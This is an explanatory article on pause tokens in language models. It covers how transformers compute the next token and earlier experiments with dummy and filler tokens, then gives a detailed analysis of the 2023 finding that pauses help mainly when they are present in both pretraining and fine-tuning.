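# Pause tokens in language model pretraining and fine-tuning

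## Dummy tokens in transformers before October 2023

A pause token is a token without content that researchers add to a language model's input so that the model performs more computation before it answers. Language models write text one token at a time, and the first token of an answer normally comes right after the last token of the question. If a question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1200 and 2175, for example, researchers can insert ten pause tokens after it and have the model answer after the tenth. The pause tokens add no information about the two numbers, but they give the model ten more positions at which to process them.

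Whether a model benefits from pause tokens depends on its training. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, October 2023) reported that pauses clearly helped when they were present in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and helped much less when they were added only in fine-tuning. Several groups had already tried similar dummy tokens, with results ranging from a small gain to harm. Understanding those results requires knowing how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, computes its next piece of text.

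### How a transformer computes the next token

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model has an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, which is a vector, or long list of numbers, that training adjusts. A prompt of K tokens therefore enters the network as K vectors, each with a code for its position added.

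A stack of L layers then transforms the vectors. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per position, in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query from the vector there, and a key and a value from each vector that the position can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The layer turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and passes the weighted sum of the values to that position. Second, a small feedforward network transforms each position's vector separately. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that they produce text from left to right and use a causal mask to prevent each position from attending to later ones.

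After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks the next token from those probabilities.

During training, the model runs over real text, and the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pretraining minimises the loss over a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as questions with their answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed.

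Because each position can attend to earlier ones, the loss at one position also shapes what the network computes at those earlier positions. The network could therefore learn to use a position with no content of its own to compute something that a later prediction needs.

### Width and depth

A transformer computes K vectors in each of L layers before it produces the next token, for a total of K × L vector computations. The architecture fixes L, and K is the number of tokens in the text so far. Goyal and colleagues call this limit arbitrary. For example, a short question with hard arithmetic gets less computation than a long question with no arithmetic. Adding M pause tokens after the prompt raises the count to (K + M) × L. In a 24-layer model, ten pause tokens after a 100-token prompt raise it from 2,400 to 2,640.

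Pauses increase only computational width, the number of positions that the model processes in parallel in each layer, which rises from K to K + M. Computational depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another, stays at L. A vector in layer 7 can draw only on vectors from layer 6, whatever their position, so information moves up one layer at a time regardless of the number of positions. Information that reaches the final layer at a pause position goes no further, because the model's output there is ignored unless the pause is the last one before the answer.

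A chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, allows more sequential computation than pause tokens do. Each token in the chain is computed by the full stack of layers and then fed back in as input, so the next token can build on that result. With M such tokens, a model with L layers can perform roughly M × L operations in sequence. Ten reasoning tokens in a 24-layer model allow about 240 sequential steps, while ten pause tokens allow only 24. The extra depth depends on the model choosing each token based on what it has computed. If it recites the numbers from 1 to 10, the text is the same whatever it has computed, so the tokens add no depth. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) make the same distinction in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, where they explain that repeated dots leave room for computation in the hidden vectors, but that no dot can depend on the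 result of an earlier one in the way a reasoning step can.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) uses the greatest common divisor as an example of what width can and cannot do. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method, divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 2175 and 1200 the remainders are 975, 225, 75 and 0, so the answer is 75. Each division must wait for the previous one to finish, so this method needs depth. In a cruder method, an early layer could assign a candidate divisor to each extra position, a middle layer could test all the candidates against both numbers at once, and a later layer could pick the largest that passed. This needs few layers and many positions, and it works only if the right divisor is among the candidates.

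A commenter under Sachan's post argued that a meaningless string, identical for every question, can neither tell the model about the task nor store intermediate work, so it should at best have no effect. Another replied that even though the string is fixed, the hidden vectors above it vary because they draw on the question through attention, and they can hold whatever information the network puts there. The reply is right about the architecture, but only experiments can show whether any real model has learned to store anything in those vectors.

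### Dummy tokens in training: memory and thinking

In the oldest of these experiments, *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) added tokens for a different purpose, to give the model more storage. A transformer stores information about a text in the vectors of the text's own tokens, so information about the whole sequence shares space with information about single words. They put up to 20 learnable memory tokens in front of the input, and in the simplest version of the model they changed nothing else.

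Their main test was German-to-English translation, using models trained from scratch on that task with the memory tokens present throughout. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures the overlap between machine and human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A six-layer model scored 24.65 without memory tokens, 25.07 with ten and 25.58 with twenty. A four-layer model scored 19.01 without them and between 19.14 and 19.17 with five, ten or twenty. In language modelling on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, twenty memory tokens lowered the perplexity of a Transformer-XL model from 24.09 to 23.95.

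Burtsev and colleagues also changed the number of memory tokens after training. The score of a translation model trained with twenty fell from 25.58 to 3.87 when it was given none, and that of a model trained with ten fell from 25.07 to 7.87 when it was given thirty. These drops leave little doubt that the trained networks had come to depend on their memory positions. They are a poor measure of how much the positions help, though, because a network trained without any scored 24.65.

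The part of the paper most relevant to later work on pauses is a smaller experiment with an existing BERT model, which had been pretrained without memory tokens. Burtsev and colleagues added five, ten or twenty of them only for fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Ten tokens raised one score for recognising paraphrases from 90.2 to 91.3 but lowered the score for judging grammaticality from 62.9 to 60.6. Five tokens raised the score on a textual inference task from 65.0 to 68.0, but it fell to 60.2 when the classifier used the memory positions instead of BERT's usual summary token. Burtsev and colleagues count improvements on six of nine tasks, but they appear to compare one baseline with the best of five memory variants, and they describe the results as mixed in the abstract. Goyal and colleagues later summarised the whole paper as showing minimal gains, which is fair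 for BERT but slightly understates the results for the six-layer translation model.

How far this work carries over to decoder-only models depends on where the tokens are placed. The encoder of a translation model, like BERT, reads in both directions, so a memory token at the front can gather information from the whole sentence. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022) point out in *Recurrent Memory Transformer* that memory tokens at the start of a decoder-only model's input cannot attend to the text after them, while those at the end can attend to the text but are not visible to it. Under a strict causal mask, dummy tokens placed before a question would therefore hold the same vectors for every question. Dummy tokens placed after the question can use it in their computation, and the answer that follows can draw on the result.

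In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, work that dates from a 2023 conference, Herel and Mikolov (2024) added tokens to give a language model extra computation. They used an LSTM with one hidden layer of 450 units rather than a transformer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text token by token and carries its hidden state forward. Each thinking token therefore adds a sequential step, and so adds depth, which a pause in a transformer does not. They inserted one thinking token after every word, trained the network on that text from the start, and excluded the loss on thinking tokens from the perplexity. They then repeated the experiment with two and three thinking tokens per word.

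| Validation perplexity | No thinking tokens | One per word | Two per word | Three per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Economics textbook | 49.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics questions | 19.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

Perplexity did not improve on any dataset as a whole. Herel and Mikolov suggest that with more thinking tokens, the network is more likely to forget what came before them. The paper reports gains only on individual sentences, which Herel and Mikolov found by searching for those where the two models differed most. Goyal and colleagues describe these as small perplexity gains on reasoning tasks. Perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1 on a question about the remainder of 8922293 divided by 263, and from 24.3 to 19.8 on one about converting a number between bases.

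The first of these looks even weaker in the paper's list of the probabilities that each model gave to every word of the question and its answer. The thinking tokens raised the probability of the word "remainder" from 0.06 to 0.39 and roughly tripled the tiny probability of the number 8922293. Of these three, only the answer, 18, requires a calculation, and its probability fell slightly, from 0.0202 to 0.0192. Vennam, Valente and colleagues, including Herel, later tried the idea in transformers and called the gains marginal in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2024).

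### Filler tokens at inference only

Two studies in 2023 added filler tokens to the input of already trained models, with no further training. These tokens were ordinary symbols, such as full stops, that needed no new embeddings. The studies examined whether a written chain of thought reflects how a model reaches its answer. If a row of dots helped as much as written reasoning, the benefit would come from the extra token positions rather than the wording.

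In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude according to Sachan, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, each a space followed by three full stops. They varied the filler in steps of five tokens, from none to the length of the longest chain in the sample. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets. It fell slightly with longer filler on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, perhaps because the model's training data contained nothing similar.

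The result is clear but limited, because on most of these tasks chain-of-thought reasoning brought little improvement for filler to reproduce. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. It added less than five points on the other tasks, except on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the right continuation of a text and reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points. AQuA therefore provides the main evidence that extra positions alone do not replace a chain of thought. Since filler appeared only at inference, the experiment could show only that this model, with the training it had, made no use of it. Goyal and colleagues also interpret the result this way, suggesting that an off-the-shelf model had presumably not learned to use the new pathways.

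Sachan, at Redwood Research, tested Lanham's idea on more models, using filler that the model had to write itself. Each prompt contained three worked examples with filler between the question and the answer, either a count up to some number or the first letters of the alphabet. Sachan dropped dots and stock phrases after they did poorly in early trials. The four tasks were primary- and middle-school word problems (GSM8K), the next term of a quadratic sequence, greatest common divisors, and sums of 10 to 15 small numbers. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which were tested on only some of the tasks, did not improve and often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. Sachan then tested the older GPT-3 models on thirteen tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and measured the probability of the correct answer to detect effects too small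 to show up in accuracy. There were none, though Sachan later thought the choice of tasks was probably a mistake, since most of them require sequential steps and so benefit little from extra parallel computation.

GPT-4 was the exception, gaining about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a statistically significant improvement that persisted under a second prompt format. Its performance on quadratic sequences didn't change, and the results for addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to show a clear trend. This pattern would be odd if GPT-4 was using the filler positions for parallel computation, because the divisor task is the one with an obvious parallel method, while Sachan had classed word problems among the tasks that depend on sequential steps.

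In the comments under the post, one reader offered two explanations that don't involve computation at the filler positions. Strange text might push GPT-4 out of habits it had learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training that may have made it worse at mathematics. Or, if GPT-4 consists of several sub-networks and a mechanism that chooses between them, the strange text might send the question to a stronger one. Sachan doubted both explanations, because GPT-3.5 had gone through similar feedback training and showed no such gain, and because it would be surprising for the mechanism to send ordinary mathematics problems to the wrong sub-network. Nobody in the exchange could inspect GPT-4, so the question stayed open. GPT-4's gain now looks less unusual, since Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, and *Reading Between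 the Dots* (2026) both report gains from filler in more recent models with no special training for it.

By October 2023, however, studies had found only small gains from training models with dummy tokens on the task they were tested on, mixed results from adding the tokens during fine-tuning, and almost no gains from adding them only at inference. None of these studies had included dummy tokens in a language model's general pretraining and then fine-tuned the model on other tasks.

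## How pauses enter pretraining, fine-tuning and inference

Goyal and colleagues added dummy tokens to a language model's general pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. Their three procedures, pause-pretraining, pause-fine-tuning and pause-inference, all use the same pause token, which they created outside the ordinary vocabulary and repeated wherever they wanted a longer delay. They chose a new token over full stops, which Lanham and colleagues had used as filler, because full stops already have a role in written English and a model might fail to distinguish that role from the new one of delaying an answer.

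All copies of the pause token share one embedding. The paper reports that this adds 1,024 parameters, but it also lists an embedding size of 2,048 for the larger of the two models tested. Either figure is about a millionth of that model's 1.35 billion parameters. One embedding is too small to store much from the training data, so any sizeable gain has to come from the rest of the network.

### Pause-pretraining

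In a set of questions and answers, the obvious place for a delay is between the question and the answer. Ordinary text has no such place, because every token is both something to predict and context for what follows. Goyal and colleagues therefore scattered the pauses at random, using this procedure:

1. Take a sequence of 2,048 tokens from the pretraining text.
2. Insert pause tokens at uniformly random places, amounting to 10 percent of the sequence length. This adds about 205 pauses and makes the sequence about 2,253 tokens long.
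3. Trim the sequence back to 2,048 tokens. If the cut comes at the end, about 186 pauses and 1,862 real tokens remain on average.
4. Have the model predict each next token, and compute the loss only where the next token is a real one.
5. Update all the parameters, including the pause embedding.

The fourth step is loss masking. Let z₁, z₂, …, zₙ be the tokens of the sequence with its pauses, and let S be the set of positions k at which the next token, zₖ₊₁, is a pause. The loss is then

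loss = Σ −log P(zₖ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₖ), summed over every k from 1 to n − 1 that is not in S.

P is still the model's probability for the actual next token, but the context now includes any pauses. If the sequence has no pauses, S is empty and the formula is the ordinary pretraining loss.

*Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with the sentence "Donald lost his mind", inserting two pauses before the last word and numbering the positions from 0.

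| Position | Input token | Next token | Does the prediction count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Donald | lost | Yes |
| 1 | lost | his | Yes |
| 2 | his | pause | No |
| 3 | pause | pause | No |
| 4 | pause | mind | Yes |

The two pauses move the model's prediction of "mind" from position 2, straight after "his", to position 4. The training loss excludes the outputs at "his" and at the first pause, because a pause follows each of them. It includes the output at the second pause, because a real word comes next. The model learns from three predictions in this sentence, with or without the pauses.

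Training still affects what the network computes at the ignored positions. It works backwards from each loss term, computing a gradient that measures how a small change in each vector or parameter would change the loss. For "mind", the gradient starts at the last layer of position 4 and passes down through the layers there. Through attention, it also reaches the lower-layer vectors at positions 0 to 3, which include "his" and the first pause. Only the last-layer vectors at positions 2 and 3 receive no gradient, since nothing uses them. Both pauses contribute to the pause embedding's gradient. The loss terms for "lost" and "his" contribute nothing to it, because the causal mask prevents the positions that predict them from attending to the pauses. If the text continued after "mind", later words could attend to both pauses, and the loss on those words would also affect the computation there.

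### What loss masking changes

Goyal and colleagues argued for masking on the grounds that the pauses were meant only to delay the model's output, and that training the model to produce them would be a pointless distraction. A later experiment gives this argument some support, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which had been pretrained without pauses. They placed pauses inside the answers, at the ends of reasoning steps or lines of code, and trained one version with masking and another that also had to predict the pauses.

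| Average score | No pauses | Pauses, not masked | Pauses, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (five tests) | 51.4 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Code (four tests) | 65.2 | 64.9 | 67.7 |

Masking helped on all four code tests. The mathematics average depends heavily on one small set of competition problems, where the masked version scored 37.5 and the unmasked version 27.5. On the other four mathematics tests, masking raised scores by only 0.7 points on average.

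Masking also removes the direct training signal from the real token before a pause. In ordinary training, the vector at "his" is trained to predict "mind", but with a pause after it, that vector can hold information for later positions to use. Kim and colleagues tested this idea with a smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on 3,000 synthetic mathematics problems with a pause after the full stop that ends each reasoning step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the step's numerical answer from the hidden vector at the full stop. The probe succeeded 28.2 percent of the time with masked pauses, compared with 13.3 percent for a model fine-tuned without pauses. It reached 27.0 percent when the model was also trained to predict the pauses, so nearly all of the improvement came from inserting the pause rather than masking it.

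A model trained with masking never learns to produce pauses, so the user has to choose how many to insert. The model also has no information about how many are coming. Galashov and colleagues point out that at position 3 in their example, the input doesn't indicate whether another pause or a real word will follow. The model must therefore be ready to predict "mind" at every step, which may prevent it from spreading a longer computation over the whole run of pauses.

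### The equal token budget

Goyal and colleagues pretrained the standard model and the pause model on 200 billion tokens each, slightly more than one pass through C4, a large collection of English web text. The pauses count towards the 200 billion, so both models processed the same number of positions and neither had a computational advantage in pretraining.

The pause model therefore saw less real text than the standard model, 90 percent as much according to Goyal and colleagues, or 91 percent (about 182 billion tokens) by the trimming arithmetic above. It also had roughly a tenth fewer predictions to learn from, because only real tokens count as targets. Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for the standard model and reused those settings for the others. These choices all favour the standard model, so if the pause model does better on later tasks, extra pretraining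 text or computation cannot be the reason.

Models with and without pauses do equal computation only in pretraining. In fine-tuning and inference, pauses lengthen the prompt without replacing any of it, so the pause model does more computation.

### Pause-fine-tuning and pause-inference

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a target answer. Goyal and colleagues appended 10 or 50 pause tokens to the prompt, using the same number for every example in a given run. If the answer consists of the tokens t₁, …, t_T, the loss is

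loss = Σ −log P(tⱼ | prompt, pauses, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over j from 1 to T.

During fine-tuning, only answer tokens count as targets. In the greatest-common-divisor question with ten pauses, the output at the tenth pause predicts the first answer token, and the loss excludes the outputs at the first nine. The second answer token follows the first with no pauses between them, though it can still attend to all ten earlier pauses. As in pretraining, training can update every parameter, including the pause embedding.

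Pause-inference uses the same layout. The user appends the pauses to a new prompt, normally as many as in fine-tuning, and discards the model's outputs until the last pause. From there the model writes its answer as usual.

A model pretrained without pauses can learn to use them only from its fine-tuning examples, and there may be few of these. Fine-tuning the larger model used 16,000 examples for HellaSwag (1,000 batches of 16) and 2.56 million for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions (10,000 batches of 256), counting repeats. At ten pauses per example, that is between 160,000 and 26 million pause tokens, compared with about 18 billion in pause-pretraining.

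### Attention in both directions

Goyal and colleagues used a causal mask in pretraining. In fine-tuning and inference, they let the model attend to the whole prompt in both directions. The prompt here includes the pauses, so the words of a question can attend to the pauses that come after it. Answer tokens can still attend only to earlier tokens.

This changes how the network can use a pause. In the pretraining example, "his" cannot use information from the pauses after it. But in a fine-tuning prompt, a word can pass information to a later pause in one layer and receive the result in the next, though the number of layers stays the same.

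Two-way attention also makes the pauses in a run more alike. Under the causal mask, each pause can attend to one more position than the pause before it. All ten pauses start from the same embedding, and with two-way attention they can also attend to the same positions, so the network has to rely on their position codes to give each one a different part of a computation.

These fine-tuning experiments used two-way attention, which let pauses placed before a question attend to it. Placing them first was therefore less of a handicap than it would be under a causal mask. Both standard and pause-pretrained models had to switch from one-way to two-way attention, so the switch alone does not favour either.

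### Isolated pauses in pretraining, long runs afterwards

Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in how the pauses are grouped. The 2023 paper gives no distribution of run lengths, but random insertion can be approximated by treating each position in a pretraining sequence as a pause with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A run of at least r pauses begins wherever a real token is followed by r pauses, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1ʳ.

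| Run of at least | Expected number per 2,048-token sequence | Expected number in 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pause | 184 | 18 billion |
| 2 pauses | 18 | 1.8 billion |
| 3 pauses | 1.8 | 180 million |
| 5 pauses | 0.018 | 1.8 million |
| 10 pauses | 0.00000018 | 18 |
| 50 pauses | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Under this assumption, nine in ten runs are a single pause. A run of ten or more would occur about 18 times in all of pretraining, which contains nearly 100 million sequences. Lowering the share of pauses to 9.1 percent, to allow for the trimming, reduces this to about seven. A run of 50 would never occur. Every fine-tuning example, by contrast, contains a run of 10 or 50 pauses.

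Pause-pretraining therefore gives a model almost no practice with the solid block of pauses it meets later. In about 90 percent of cases, it still has to predict the next real token directly after another real token. It does get plenty of practice with pauses further back, because a token near the end of a sequence can attend to the roughly 180 pauses scattered before it. This might teach the model to store useful results at pause positions, which it could then also do within a block. Fine-tuning might instead teach it how to use the block, starting from a pause embedding that already works. Either explanation would fit the gains that Goyal and colleagues found with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and their experiment did not distinguish between the two.

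The mismatch could also mean that random insertion understates what pause-pretraining can do. Galashov and colleagues describe the 2023 insertions as random and infrequent, and in their own training they placed pauses after every real token. They also used a different pause token for each place in a run, so the network did not have to distinguish identical tokens by position alone.

### How pause training differs from prompt tuning

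Pause-fine-tuning resembles prompt tuning, an older method that also adds learned vectors to a model's input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a short series of trainable vectors in front of the input and froze the rest of the model. The vectors differed from one another, and each task had its own set. For their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, five vectors contained 20,480 parameters. They aimed to adapt one model to many tasks without storing a separate copy for each.

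In prompt tuning, the added vectors have to hold everything the model learns about the task. When Lester and colleagues started these vectors from the embeddings of the task's possible answers, such as class names in a classification task, the trained vectors usually stayed closest to those words. A pause token has a single vector, repeated 10 or 50 times, while fine-tuning changes the whole network around it. The network's parameters can store what the model learns about the task, so little of it has to be stored in the pause vector.

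Goyal and colleagues add that prompt tuning and pause-fine-tuning should be judged by different standards. Prompt tuning changes far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning, so it succeeds if it performs as well. Pause-fine-tuning changes all the parameters that ordinary fine-tuning does, plus one embedding, and gives the model more computation, so it is worthwhile only if it performs better than ordinary fine-tuning.

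Methods like prompt tuning don't change pretraining, whereas pause training benefits from changing it. But prompt tuning still depends on how the model was pretrained. Lester and colleagues used T5, a model pretrained to fill in gaps in text, and most sizes performed poorly with learned prompts. Performance improved after they continued training it on ordinary text continuation for up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of its original pretraining. The largest version did well without this extra training.

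## The 2023 comparison: pauses in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither

To find out at which stage of training pauses matter, Goyal and colleagues pretrained one model on ordinary text and another on text with pauses. They then fine-tuned each model on the same tasks, once with pauses and once without, giving four conditions.

| | Fine-tuning without pauses | Fine-tuning with pauses |
|---|---|---|
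| **Ordinary pretraining** | No pauses | Fine-tuning pauses only |
| **Pause-pretraining** | Pretraining pauses only | Pauses in both stages |

Only the models fine-tuned with pauses had pauses at inference.

The condition with no pauses is the baseline. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning tests whether an existing model can learn to use the extra positions from task examples. This condition matters most in practice because, if it worked, anyone could add pauses to an off-the-shelf model without paying for a new pretraining run.

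Using pauses only in pretraining has no practical use, since the model gets no extra positions when it answers. Goyal and colleagues included this condition purely for analysis. Pretraining on text with random pauses might improve the network's hidden vectors in general, so that the model does better even on prompts without pauses. This condition measures how much of any gain from using pauses in both stages comes from that improvement rather than from extra computation at inference.

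A model with pauses in both stages has the same fine-tuning and the same computation at inference as one with pauses only in fine-tuning, so the two differ only in pretraining. It has the same pretrained network as a model with pauses only in pretraining, and differs from it only in the pauses after pretraining. It differs from the baseline in both its pretraining and the later pauses.

### Models, tasks and runs

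The larger model, called 1B, has 1.35 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the smaller, called 130M, has 136 million in 12 layers. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned and tested both on nine tasks:

- SQuAD and CoQA ask questions about a passage in the prompt. In SQuAD, every answer is a phrase from the passage.
- WebQuestions and Natural Questions ask for facts with no passage to consult.
- CommonSenseQA and PhysicalIQA test everyday knowledge, the second about how physical objects behave.
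- GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems.
- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a long passage.
- HellaSwag asks for the right continuation of a text.

Five of the tasks use exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. GSM8K uses accuracy, and the other three use F1, which in question answering gives partial credit for overlapping words. CommonSenseQA is normally multiple-choice, but here the model had to write out its answer, so the task uses EM.

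For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the two pretrained 1B models with 0, 10 or 50 pauses. They ran each of these six settings five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. Across the nine tasks, that makes 270 fine-tuning runs for the larger model size, all starting from the same two pretrained models.

### Results for the larger model

| Task and measure | No pauses | Fine-tuning only, 10 | Fine-tuning only, 50 | Pretraining only | Both, 10 | Both, 50 |
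|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (EM) | 36.4 ± 2.5 | 36.6 ± 2.2 | 40.2 ± 3.2 | 38.4 ± 2.9 | 51.7 ± 2.3 | 55.9 ± 1.0 |
| CommonSenseQA (EM) | 26.9 ± 2.9 | 28.8 ± 2.8 | 28.7 ± 2.0 | 27.7 ± 2.7 | 34.8 ± 1.2 | 32.3 ± 0.8 |
| Natural Questions (EM) | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 24.3 ± 1.4 | 23.9 ± 1.3 | 24.3 ± 7.5 | 24.9 ± 1.3 | 26.9 ± 0.4 |
| LAMBADA (EM) | 16.4 ± 1.7 | 18.4 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 0.6 | 13.7 ± 5.1 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 18.5 ± 0.2 |
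| WebQuestions (EM) | 13.7 ± 2.1 | 9.0 ± 4.4 | 12.4 ± 2.6 | 15.0 ± 2.5 | 13.8 ± 3.7 | 16.0 ± 1.6 |
| CoQA (F1) | 29.9 ± 1.0 | 30.7 ± 0.5 | 30.3 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 0.3 | 31.3 ± 1.1 | 31.6 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 7.5 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 6.5 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.5 | 8.5 ± 0.9 | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| PhysicalIQA (F1) | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 0.2 | 74.0 ± 0.2 | 74.1 ± 0.2 | 74.1 ± 0.1 | 74.2 ± 0.2 |
| HellaSwag (F1) | 37.8 ± 0.1 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 37.8 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 0.1 | 37.7 ± 0.2 | 37.8 ± 0.2 |

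The model with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the baseline on every task except HellaSwag. Its score rose by 19.5 points on SQuAD and 7.9 on CommonSenseQA, but by no more than 3.3 on any other task and by less than one on PhysicalIQA.

The abstract, including the version Goyal and colleagues published at the ICLR 2024 conference, gives the SQuAD gain as 18 percent, which doesn't quite match any of the scores. The score rose from 36.4 for the baseline to 55.9 with 50 pauses, a gain of 19.5 points, or 54 percent in relative terms. An appendix on computation attributes the 18 percent to ten pauses, but the gain with ten pauses was 15.3 points. The abstract's other two figures, 8 percent on CommonSenseQA and 1 percent on GSM8K, do match the gains with ten pauses, measured in percentage points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, but 19.5 points is the better number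 to quote.

When pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, most of the improvement disappeared. Goyal and colleagues report smaller gains on about five of the nine tasks, and performance equal to or below the baseline on the others. With the better of the two pause counts, scores rose by 3.8 points on SQuAD, 2.1 on LAMBADA, 1.9 on CommonSenseQA, 0.8 on CoQA, and 0.7 each on Natural Questions and PhysicalIQA, and did not change on HellaSwag. Scores on GSM8K and WebQuestions fell below the baseline with either number of pauses.

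The share of the gain that came from fine-tuning pauses alone varied widely by task. On SQuAD, CommonSenseQA and Natural Questions, they gave between a fifth and a quarter of the improvement seen with pauses in both stages. On LAMBADA they gave 2.1 of 2.4 points, and on PhysicalIQA 0.7 of 0.9, so pause-pretraining added almost nothing on those two tasks. Galashov and colleagues summarise the 2023 result as showing consistent benefits only with pauses in both stages. This is accurate only with the word "consistent", because some tasks also improved without pause-pretraining.

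Goyal and colleagues also gave the baseline model 10 or 50 full stops after the prompt at inference, with no training on them, and found no gain. This agrees with the earlier result from Lanham and colleagues. The SQuAD improvement therefore cannot come from extra positions alone, since the baseline model had those too.

### How much of the gain depends on the combination

If pause-pretraining and pause-fine-tuning helped independently, using both would improve the score by about the sum of their separate effects. Any gain beyond that sum is the interaction:

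interaction = (gain with both) − (gain from fine-tuning pauses only) − (gain from pretraining pauses only).

On SQuAD with 50 pauses, using pauses only in fine-tuning adds 3.8 points, and using them only in pretraining adds 2.0. Using them in both adds 19.5 points, 13.7 more than the sum of the separate gains. Using pauses in fine-tuning and inference therefore adds 17.5 points to the pause-pretrained model, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary one.

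The interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning with pauses does not depend much on using 50 pauses or on adding the effects rather than multiplying them. With ten pauses, the interaction is 13.1 points. If each kind of training multiplied the score by a fixed factor, the expected score with 50 pauses would be 42.4, far below the observed 55.9.

The next table repeats the calculation for all nine tasks, using the pause count that worked better with pauses in both stages. The last column estimates the uncertainty of the interaction from the spread between runs. The standard error of each five-run mean is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of five, and the four standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

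| Task (number of pauses) | Gain with both | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (50) | 19.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| CommonSenseQA (10) | 7.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Natural Questions (50) | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| LAMBADA (10) | 2.4 | 2.0 | −2.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| WebQuestions (50) | 2.3 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| CoQA (50) | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
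| GSM8K (10) | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| PhysicalIQA (50) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag (50) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

SQuAD is the only task where the interaction is both large and clearly distinguishable from noise, at six times its standard error. CommonSenseQA shows an interaction in the same direction, but with much less certainty. The claim that pause-pretraining is crucial rests mainly on these two tasks.

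On GSM8K, the interaction (1.4 points) is larger than the total gain from pauses in both stages (1.0), because fine-tuning pauses alone lowered the score and the combination also made up that loss. The gain is only slightly larger than the 0.9-point spread between runs with pauses in both stages, and twice the baseline's spread of 0.5. By a standard t-test, a gap of 1.0 would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. With 50 pauses instead of ten, the gain shrinks to 0.2.

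GSM8K has a second measure, Rouge-1, which counts the words that a written solution shares with the reference solution. It rose from 42.3 to 44.2, with a spread of at most 0.5, so the wording of the solutions changed. But pretraining pauses alone raised it to 43.5 with no delay at inference, and a solution can share more words with the reference and still end in the wrong number. GSM8K is the only mathematical reasoning task of the nine, and its results are weak evidence that the model learned to calculate during pauses.

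LAMBADA's interaction of 3.1 is misleading for a different reason. It looks large only because the model with pauses in pretraining alone scored poorly, at 13.7 with a spread of 5.1. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning worked almost as well as adding them in both stages.

On CoQA and PhysicalIQA, pauses in pretraining alone produced most of the gain. Goyal and colleagues see a clear improvement in the network's representations from pause-pretraining only on these two tasks. For most of the others, they conclude that the gain must come from computation the model learned to carry out during the delay. They suggest that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards "quick" computation.

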